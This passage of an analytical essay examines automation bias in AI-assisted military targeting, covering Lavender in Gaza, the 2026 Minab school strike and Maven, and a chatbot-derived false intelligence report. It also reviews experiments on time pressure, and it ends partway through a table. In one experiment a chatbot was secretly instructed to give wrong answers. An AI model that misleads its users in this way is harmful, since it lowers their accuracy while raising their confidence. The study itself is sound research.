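The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. In a later, fuller account, the IDF (2024) said that an analyst must identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after weighing the expected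 harm to civilians in that case. The IDF also said that no one can be targeted solely because they are in the database, and it maintains that such tools make analysis more precise and reduce errors.

The denial that any system makes predictions is hard to accept. In a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained, the head of a military data science and AI centre described a system that rated people by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. Three people familiar with the army's systems also told The Washington Post that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to a militant group.

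The description of the procedure is harder to assess, because an army can have a rule and not follow it. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, argues that the IDF described how the process should work, while the officers described what happened in the first weeks of the war. He notes that the IDF had not explicitly denied the 20-second reviews. However, the IDF told Abraham that it examined each target individually, which contradicts the substance of the claim.

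Elliott also doubts that the available military lawyers could have properly reviewed targets at the speed of the campaign. The Israeli Air Force announced that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied that not every target file needs a lawyer's review and that Elliott should have treated unnamed sources with much more caution. The strike rate is also weak evidence about Lavender in particular, because Abraham's sources say its sweeping approval came more than a week after those strikes.

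### How far other evidence supports the officers

The sources are anonymous, so readers cannot check their jobs or motives, and it is difficult to judge what each officer was in a position to know. They had reason to stay anonymous, because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. The Guardian's report does not independently confirm their accounts, because +972 had shared them with the newspaper, as Fortune (2024) noted. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, finds that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy, but cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the reported claims without access to the IDF's systems.

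Abraham's sources also disagree about timing. One officer, E., said the heavy bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and then stopped, mainly to save munitions. But others said the approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war, and one said the army was adding tens of thousands of names to its tracking software some weeks later. If E. is right about the whole army, much of the bombing of junior militants happened before officers had permission to take Lavender's lists as they stood. The officers may have worked in different units, or some may have misremembered.

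The Washington Post's investigation, the most useful later check, drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, many of them also anonymous. Its sources confirmed that Lavender scored people, and one said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. Two others said the army had originally required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that in some cases poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all.

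But the Post also reported that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel, a related system that suggested targets such as buildings and tunnels, could take anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Twenty seconds was therefore not a universal standard, though some reviews may still have been that short, since practice may have varied by unit, week and kind of target. The figures of 37,000 names and 10% errors come from Abraham's sources, and *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) still relied on +972 for the error rate. Human Rights Watch (2024) separately found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but it did not produce its own error rate for Lavender.

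Going by the Post's staffing figure, the number of names alone does not seem to have forced such short reviews. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the unit that produced targets. If all of them had reviewed Lavender's names, they could have spent three minutes on each of the 37,000 in about six hours of work per soldier, or an hour on each in about 15 eight-hour shifts. This overstates the time available, because they had other work, including the Gospel's recommendations. Still, the estimate fits B.'s account that the pressure came from commanders who wanted more targets each day.

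The Post also found that analysts could look up the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation had come from an algorithm or from human sources. This weakens the safeguards that the IDF describes, because a commander who does not know that software chose a target cannot give it extra scrutiny for that reason. A second or third approval then adds little protection unless someone brings new evidence.

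### Deference or an order to defer

Keating presents Lavender as an example of people relying too much on AI. Several experts +972 Magazine interviewed after its investigation put more weight on decisions by commanders and politicians. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch said the technology was a problem, but that how the army used it was a matter of "human decisions". Brian Merchant, a technology reporter, argued that AI gave militaries a rationale for violence they already wanted to commit.

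A reviewer shows deference when he is free to reject a recommendation but accepts it without checking. If he is under an order to defer, his superiors have already decided that he should accept it. The approvals look identical in a log, but the two problems need different remedies. Training officers to be sceptical may reduce deference, but officers under an order to defer would mostly have doubts and approve the target anyway.

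Most of Abraham's evidence suggests that people relied on Lavender because they were ordered to. The sources said that the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's judgment as an order, and that its commanders knew the check would not find the mistakes. One said the protocol was to go ahead even when unsure about a particular name, because the results were good enough statistically. Commanders who knowingly accept a 10% error rate understand that the machine is fallible and have decided how many mistakes to tolerate. That decision can be indefensible without involving automation bias.

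Officers also showed signs of deferring to Lavender. B. said that they checked at first and stopped once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time, as Parasuraman and Manzey would expect. He also said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine's coldness "made it easier". Officers who felt this way may have needed little persuading to follow the policy. The commanders who approved Lavender may also have trusted it too much, if they took 90% agreement on a loose definition to mean that nine out of ten names were lawful targets.

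If the IDF's account is right, more of the responsibility falls on the officers. If its rules always required an independent examination, anyone who approved a man based only on Lavender's output and the sound of his voice was breaking them, and deference to the system or haste becomes a better explanation than obedience to orders. According to the Post's sources, the army itself relaxed the requirement from two pieces of human intelligence to one, and some soldiers then broke even that rule by proceeding with none. Each unit's instructions at the time would show which failures were policy. Records of how often officers rejected a man's name, and what happened when they did, would show whether they were really free to override Lavender.

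## The strike on the school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz, while school was in session. US military records listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The mistake began in an old record that then passed through software and several human reviews, whereas Lavender's mistakes began when software scored people. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of the evidence again comes from anonymous officials, and much of it has reached the public through outlets repeating one another's reports.

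The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although NPR confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found US forces responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Counts of the dead differ. Drop Site News, an investigative outlet whose reporters spoke to teachers, parents and first responders, counted at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in all, according to CNN's Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. The number 168 appears both as a count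 of children and as a total, and someone may have confused the two.

### A record nobody corrected

The school stood on land that had once belonged to an IRGC naval unit. Military Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which shows that a wall went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg found that the walls and separate entrances were apparently finished by 2017, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, and an image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website. The record was still accurate for the naval base, less than 100 yards away, but not for the school.

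An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and logged them in a digital tool. But that tool had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets, according to Los Angeles Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

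The data may have been outdated partly because the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplied it, had other priorities. The agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy, according to New York Times reporting in Raw Story's *Trump goal that resulted in deadly school attack questioned as priority*. President Trump then made the navy a top target of the war, and officers needed records that few people had had much reason to maintain.

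The New York Times also reported that targeting officials used satellite images that were seven years old and did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown walls finished by 2017 and a playground visible in 2018. The images may have been older or less detailed than reported, or the school may have been visible and nobody recognised it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, points out that reviewers who did not compare new photographs with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that they were looking at a military site.

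A database that nobody updates will list bases that have closed and miss bases that have opened. A target list drawn from it contains only the first kind of error, and each one puts people at risk who have moved into a place the military used to occupy. This is embedded tool bias even though no one trained a model on skewed data, and every review that starts from the record begins with the same error.

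The reviews before the war also had to be quick. Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, and planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days, according to The New Indian Express, which relays Bloomberg. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Albergotti says that human reviewers would normally check each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours. Checking 1,000 targets in 48 hours means about 21 an hour. We can work out the minutes per target for Lavender from one officer's testimony, but we cannot do so here because nobody has said how many reviewers shared the work.

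### What Maven does

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, planned it with the Maven Smart System. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project that used computer vision to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. Palantir Technologies, a data analytics company, has since greatly expanded it. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine systems. Maven also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests munitions and a line of attack. An officer can then choose a plan by clicking on a screen.

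In late 2024, Maven added Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Officers could use the combined system to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from military work because the company refused to take part in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In March 2026, weeks after the strike on the school, the Pentagon made Maven an official "program of record" and pushed every branch of the armed forces to adopt it by September.

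The published figures on Maven's accuracy do little to explain the Minab strike. According to 2024 Pentagon data quoted by Military Times, Maven correctly identified objects roughly 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are old, and they measure how well Maven recognises objects in images. That ability made no difference at Minab, because the school reached the list through its database entry.

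According to Bloomberg, the uncorrected entry went into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven recommended the site as one of the targets for the first day. Albergotti's sources, speaking months before Bloomberg's report, thought the compound had come from a list the US had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. The two accounts are compatible, because people could have put the compound on the list years earlier and Maven could still have prioritized it for the first day.

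Maven's recommendation added no new evidence about what the building was. If reviewers took its high ranking as a sign that someone had recently confirmed the target, they would have counted the old record twice. The Tornado's missing IFF reply misled a Patriot crew in much the same way. No one has shown that reviewers of the Minab site reasoned like this, but The New Indian Express says confidence in the military label stayed high as the target passed from intelligence staff to imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders.

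### Bloomberg's account of the inquiry

In September 2026, Bloomberg described the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry after speaking to more than two dozen current and former officials. According to NDTV's summary, the officials blamed outdated intelligence, a compressed schedule, cuts to civilian-protection teams and too much reliance on AI. Some people at CENTCOM had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why.

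Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was to blame for the strike. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

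Palantir's denial and the officials' account can both be true. If Maven had no function for finding stale records, it worked as designed, and the staff were relying on a check that did not exist. This would be an unusual omission error. In Skitka's experiment, the lack of an alert usually meant that nothing was wrong, whereas the lack of a warning from Maven would have meant nothing about a record's age. Anyone reassured by it had misunderstood what the system was for, and a clear sentence in their training might have corrected that more easily than it could correct a habit of deference.

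Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the humans who gather intelligence and build target lists. Officials told The New York Times much the same in March. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search or a closer look at the satellite images could have revealed the school. He may be right about what software could do, but his sources spoke six months before Bloomberg's account and mainly explain how the site got the wrong label. If staff thought Maven was checking for outdated intelligence, that would help explain why the site was still mislabeled at the time of the strike.

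### The warnings that commanders passed over

A CNN report from July 2026 is harder to reconcile with automation bias. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly flagged outdated intelligence for re-verification. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

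If this is right, officers ignored a valid warning from the software instead of deferring to it, so training them to be more sceptical of machines would not have helped.

Both reports could still be true of different people. Junior staff may have assumed Maven would pick out bad records, while their commanders decided there was no time to deal with the warnings they already had. The public reports do not show whether the platform with the alerts was part of Maven. If it was, the staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence were at least partly right, and Palantir's description of the product would need explaining.

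An alert that a record is old is also much weaker than a finding that the building is a school. According to Cohen, the warnings were about severely outdated intelligence on potential targets in Iran, and analysts could not update everything before the strikes. If hundreds of entries carried the same warning, commanders could have learned from it that the list was risky, but not which building was a school. They would have had to delay the attack, drop the unverified targets or accept the risk. In choosing, they would have been deciding how many mistakes to tolerate, much as Israeli commanders did when they approved Lavender's lists.

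### How much of this was automation bias

Outdated data is the best-supported explanation for the strike. The sources who spoke to Semafor, Bloomberg and CNN emphasise different failures, but they all describe a record that was out of date. Trusting a bad record is not in itself automation bias, since an officer with a paper file marked "naval base" could make the same mistake. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan. By Crootof's figures, a 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed 10 civilians whom US forces had misidentified.

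Haste is also well supported as a cause, both by the officials who spoke to Bloomberg and by those who spoke to CNN. It is harder to excuse here than it was for the Patriot crews. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets differs from responding to an attack without time to plan, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. The school was not going to move, so spending another day on its record would have delayed the strike and perhaps made it less of a surprise.

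The cuts in civilian-protection staff removed people whose job was to look for evidence against a target. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these staff by about 90% across the Pentagon, leaving fewer than 20, and that CENTCOM's team had gone from 10 people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. The rules did not require such a review, and one person could hardly have reviewed the whole list. At ten minutes per target, one reviewer would have needed about 167 hours to check 1,000 targets, while ten reviewers could have finished in under 17.

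Automation bias may help explain why the remaining reviewers did not find the error. Unlike the crew that shot down the Tornado, they had plenty of contrary evidence within reach, including a school website. But their failure counts as automation bias only if they neglected that evidence because they were relying on the machine. Officials cited by Bloomberg say that some CENTCOM personnel relied on Maven too much. They do not say whether those personnel reviewed the school, or whether the reviewers would have had time to look further if they had trusted Maven less. On the public evidence, the main cause was old data approved in a hurry, and automation bias was a plausible contributor.

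Maven probably mattered most by making such a large first wave possible. The officials said it did in minutes work that had taken hours. If one entry in 200 is wrong in this way, a list of 100 targets will contain 0.5 mistakes on average and a list of 1,000 will contain five, even if people review each target just as carefully. If the time for review shrinks as the list grows, the number of mistakes will rise faster than the number of targets. An army with a faster tool can therefore do more harm even if no one defers to the tool more than before.

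*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early US military use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Such harm increased. The increase does not prove that Maven caused it, but if such systems make targeting more accurate, as their advocates claim, the improvement ought to be visible somewhere.

### What the Pentagon has not released

Pentagon investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, and CENTCOM has had their findings since April. Cohen reports that only a handful of officers are allowed to see the details of the interviews, though these could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US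 official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage and had taken longer because the failures went back years.

In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* includes the Pentagon's response that the investigation was continuing and there were "no updates to announce at this time". Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would compel the report's release. No official findings seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

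The UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said that the US had not met its duty to do "everything feasible" to check that it was attacking a military site. This judgment covers the whole process and would hold whether the reviewers trusted Maven, ignored its warnings or ran out of time.

### Changes to Maven and their limits

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a Bloomberg report of September 2026. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more publicly available information about civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before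 a strike.

These changes address the failure in Minab quite directly, since a program that compared the target entry with the school's website could have flagged the error in seconds. But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself, so a bad entry may remain there and reappear in another list. Some defence officials warn privately that the chance of a repeat remains high, according to 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, which relays Bloomberg's report in Russian.

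Better flags also leave two problems unsolved. First, if CNN's sources are right, commanders already had warnings and chose to proceed, and they could do the same with the new ones. Second, some staff wrongly believed before the strike that Maven checked for stale intelligence. Now that it does, they have a better reason to rely on it instead of checking themselves, as Skitka's students did with their aid. Whether the new checks help overall will depend on how many bad records they miss, and the Pentagon has not published that figure.

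Witnesses raised the wider problem in September 2026 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body. According to Military Times, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. In Minab, extra time alone would not have been enough if reviewers had spent it looking at the same old record.

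The commission opened with a case in which a soldier did have other information. In Kirkuk in 2004, an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had very little time, but he could see the man's face, whereas the people who approved the Minab strike worked from a label and images that may have been years old.

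Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked the commission how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Without such checks, nobody can calculate what share of Maven's bad recommendations human reviewers catch. We know of one failure among 1,000 targets, but not whether reviewers removed 50 other bad entries or none. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties record whether AI was involved, which the law does not specifically require. Feldstein also cautioned against blaming AI for every problem, since it can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images.

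### The false report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, human reviewers caught an error that began with AI, though only at the last moment. In spring 2026, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed in September that the claim was false (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026).

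Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated as ordinary intelligence. Four sources said the military moved towards intercepting the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, with aircraft already in the air, when officials looked more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce the report and called off the operation. One source said that it "almost started a war".

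Keating considers the analyst's report an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That is a reasonable guess about the analyst, but the officials who prepared the raid did not know that a chatbot had been involved, so they cannot have been deferring to one. They trusted a colleague's report, which the second use of AI had put in the usual format. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of the source. Israeli commanders who did not know whether Lavender had suggested a target had a similar problem.

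CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and the command in Hawaii did not respond to its questions. It is also unclear what prompted the closer look, so we cannot tell whether a routine check worked or somebody happened to be suspicious. The source of the error is a little uncertain too, since The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst and Hindustan Times attributes it to the chatbot. The manifest would help settle this. If it plainly described a harmless cargo, the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer despite having contrary evidence at hand, but if it was vague, an analyst working without AI might have made the same mistake.

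## Experiments that put a time limit on AI-assisted decisions

In Gaza and Minab, haste coincided with orders from above, old data and missing information, so neither case shows the effect of haste alone. In an experiment, researchers can give everyone the same task and the same AI, set a time limit for only some of them, and compare the results.

Under a time limit, people may make more mistakes just because they have less time to think, as they would without AI. They may also rely more on the AI's answer, and only this second effect is an increase in deference. Suppose people get 60% of questions right alone and 45% with a faulty AI. If a time limit lowers those figures to 50% and 35%, the AI still lowers accuracy by 15 points, so the time limit has made people less accurate without making them more deferential.

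### A chatbot made secretly right or wrong

The largest test comes from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), which reports three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Each person answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

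Participants with access to the AI could consult a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o on each question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some questions and the tempting wrong answer on others, always with a short explanation. Participants were free to ignore the chatbot.

The first experiment had no time limit. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened it on a little over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 79.8% of its wrong answers. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

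Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, so some participants would have given them without opening the chatbot. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, though that average includes questions on which people never consulted the chatbot.

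Shaw and Nave added a time limit in their second experiment. They gave 228 people 30 seconds per question, with a visible countdown, and let another 257 take as long as they liked. If the time ran out, the answer counted as wrong. Everyone could use the chatbot except on one randomly placed question.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the question without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
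| Correct on the questions with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Questions on which people opened the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Right answers followed, once people had opened it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Wrong answers followed, once people had opened it | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit made people much less accurate, but they were no more likely to consult the chatbot or to follow its wrong answers. They followed fewer of its right answers, perhaps because some of them opened it and then ran out of time. They also seemed worse at telling right advice from wrong, but this difference was not statistically significant.

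The pooled results from all three experiments distinguish more clearly between lower accuracy and greater deference to the chatbot. The time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points when people had no chatbot, 13.5 when the chatbot was right and 11.3 when it was wrong. If the limit had made people more deferential, it should have lowered accuracy more when the chatbot was wrong than when there was no chatbot. It lowered accuracy slightly less, although accuracy with a wrong chatbot was already low and had less room to fall.

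A correct chatbot did limit the loss of accuracy under the time limit for people who used it. Among those who opened it at least twice, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell further among people who used it once or never, from 51.5% to 34.0%. But participants chose how often to use the chatbot, and frequent users already trusted AI more, so the comparison does not show how the chatbot would have affected the others.

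### Where the "tripled odds" come from

In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece in The Stanford Daily, Gupta (2026) wrote that the 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds of surrendering to a faulty AI instead of overriding it. The study does report an odds ratio of 3.19, but this does not mean that three times as many people followed the wrong answer. That would be impossible, because about three-quarters of them did so without a limit.

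The ratio comes from the pooled analysis and covers questions where people opened the chatbot and it was wrong. Shaw and Nave sorted these into three outcomes. The shares below for questions without a time limit are approximate, because they are worked back from the rounded changes in the paper.

| Outcome when the chatbot was wrong | Ordinary conditions | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | about 76% | 80% |
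| Rejected it and answered correctly | about 18% | 6% |
| Rejected it and still answered wrongly | about 6% | 14% |

The odds compare the top row with the middle row and leave out the bottom one. They roughly triple, from about 4 to 1 in ordinary conditions to about 13 to 1 under the time limit. Most of the increase comes from the fall in correct rejections, since the share who followed the chatbot rose by only about four points.

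The estimate is also very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the data are compatible with almost no change or with a nearly tenfold one. The pooled analysis brings in people from the two experiments without a timed group, which makes it weaker evidence than the second experiment's randomised comparison, where following fell slightly. (The two analyses also disagree on how many people followed wrong advice under the limit, 80% against 72.3%. They may treat unanswered questions differently.)

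Gupta is therefore close to the paper's wording but leaves out that an override had to produce the right answer. This matters because he is writing about war. An officer who doubts a target only has to refuse it, while someone who doubts a chatbot's answer to a puzzle still has to solve the puzzle, and 30 seconds may not be enough. Time pressure seems to do much more damage when the reviewer must also supply the correct answer. In that case the catch rate in the table falls from 18% to 6%, compared with a fall from about 24% to 20% if any rejection counts as a catch.

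### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Most of these participants had no special skill at the task, but *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 people who work with tissue samples professionally, nearly all of them pathologists. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images of stained tissue. Pathologists make this estimate routinely, because some genetic tests are unreliable if a sample contains too little tumour.

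The experts first worked alone. Two weeks later they saw the same images again with an estimate from a real AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of them. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing.

In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (7%), participants replaced a correct earlier judgment with a wrong one that agreed with the AI, which the study counted as automation bias. In another 29, the AI helped participants correct a wrong judgment. Of the 38 cases of automation bias, 19 occurred with the countdown and 19 without it.

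The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those on which the AI was right, rather than a share of the AI's errors that the experts failed to catch. It therefore can't be compared with the 72% or 80% from the chatbot experiments. Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI. People do not give identical estimates two weeks apart, and an expert who guessed 24% in the first round and 26% in the second crossed the threshold. There was no group that repeated the task without AI, which would have shown how often this happens.

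The errors did look larger under time pressure. The experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points in the 19 timed cases, compared with 19.4 in the 19 untimed ones. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference for significance because there were so few cases. The estimates varied widely in both groups, and a rough calculation from the published spreads puts the margin of error on the eight-point difference at about 12 points either way. It is therefore plausible, but weakly supported, that time pressure made these errors worse. The equal counts are also less conclusive than they look. Even if we treat every estimate as independent, which exaggerates the precision, the true rates could differ by about four percentage points.

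Better evidence for greater deference comes from all the AI-assisted estimates together. Rosbach and colleagues scored reliance as

|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|),

where I is the expert's initial estimate, A is the AI's and F is the final one. An expert who starts at 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference.

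However, this score ignores the direction of the change. If an expert starts at 30%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and drops to 25%, the score is 0.25, even though the expert moved away from the AI's estimate. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, so some of the rise could be noise.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this with a regression that estimates how much weight the AI and the expert's own earlier estimate each had in the final answer. Under the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the earlier estimate's fell from 0.57 to 0.50. But a hurried first estimate is a less reliable record of what the expert would normally think, so its weight could fall even if experts deferred to the AI no more than before. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

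The 2026 paper covers the same experiment. It is described as an extension of the earlier analysis and has the same 28 participants, 560 estimates and 38 harmful changes. A companion paper on confirmation bias, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), appears to use the same data too, since it reports the same number of estimates and the same rise in reliance from 0.49 to 0.55. The three papers therefore seem to draw on one group of pathologists, so they shouldn't be counted as three independent findings.

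### Puzzles where haste did raise deference

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) shows the clearest rise in deference. Online participants played doctors who used a set of logical rules to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less effective one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise.

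Two on-screen timers created the time pressure. One counted down the whole session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each patient, turning red and showing negative numbers if the participant took longer. Participants could keep working past 60 seconds, so the limit was softer than in the chatbot or pathology experiments.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who saw the advice first agreed with the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, which was not a significant difference. But participants who had worked against the clock carried on in much the same way after the timers disappeared, which made the comparison less reliable. Real reviewers may likewise remain less careful on a quiet afternoon after a busy morning.

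The second experiment avoided the problem by giving each of 316 people either timers throughout or no timers. Among those who saw the AI's advice first, agreement with its wrong or second-best recommendations was 41% without timers and 59% with them. Among those who answered first, agreement was 36% without timers and 44% with them, which Swaroop and colleagues describe as a marginal increase.

The 18-point rise did little harm. Average scores fell from 0.77 to 0.74 for people who saw the advice first, and from 0.66 to 0.51 for people without AI. The AI gave a poor recommendation on only 40% of questions, so the extra agreement affected about 7% of answers. Half of the poor recommendations were for medicines that still earned half marks. Someone trying to treat as many aliens as possible might sensibly accept one of those to save time, so some of the extra agreement may have been reasonable.

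### Conflicting results from luggage screening and elsewhere

Earlier evidence is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (Rice and others, 2008) as evidence that people depend more on automation when time is short. The title also refers to performance gains, which one would expect if the aid was more accurate than a hurried person.

For the opposite result, they cite Rieger and Manzey (2022), *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids: The Impact of Time Pressure*. Manzey also ran the space-capsule experiments described earlier. In the paper's two experiments, participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-ray images of luggage. Some worked alone, and others had an automated aid of high or low reliability.

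When people received the aid's advice before inspecting the bag, time pressure hurt performance as much with the aid as without it. When the advice came after the inspection, time pressure hurt only the people who had no aid. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, so they must have overruled correct advice.

These results concern performance, so they don't show that people relied less on the aid under time pressure. They do count against the idea that time pressure generally makes people defer more. If hurried people had followed a highly reliable aid more closely, their performance should have moved towards the aid's, which was usually better than their own. Instead, their performance got worse when the advice came first.

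In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then decided whether to change their answer. Under time pressure, they were less likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong, and less likely to give up a wrong answer when the advice was correct. The paper suggests that stress made them rely more on the AI, but greater reliance should also have made them more likely to accept correct advice. It seems more likely that they became worse at telling good advice from bad.

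### What could reconcile the results

The three experiments with the most detailed results differ in more than their time limits.

| Experiment | How the advice arrived | Deference, without and with the limit | Performance, without and with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
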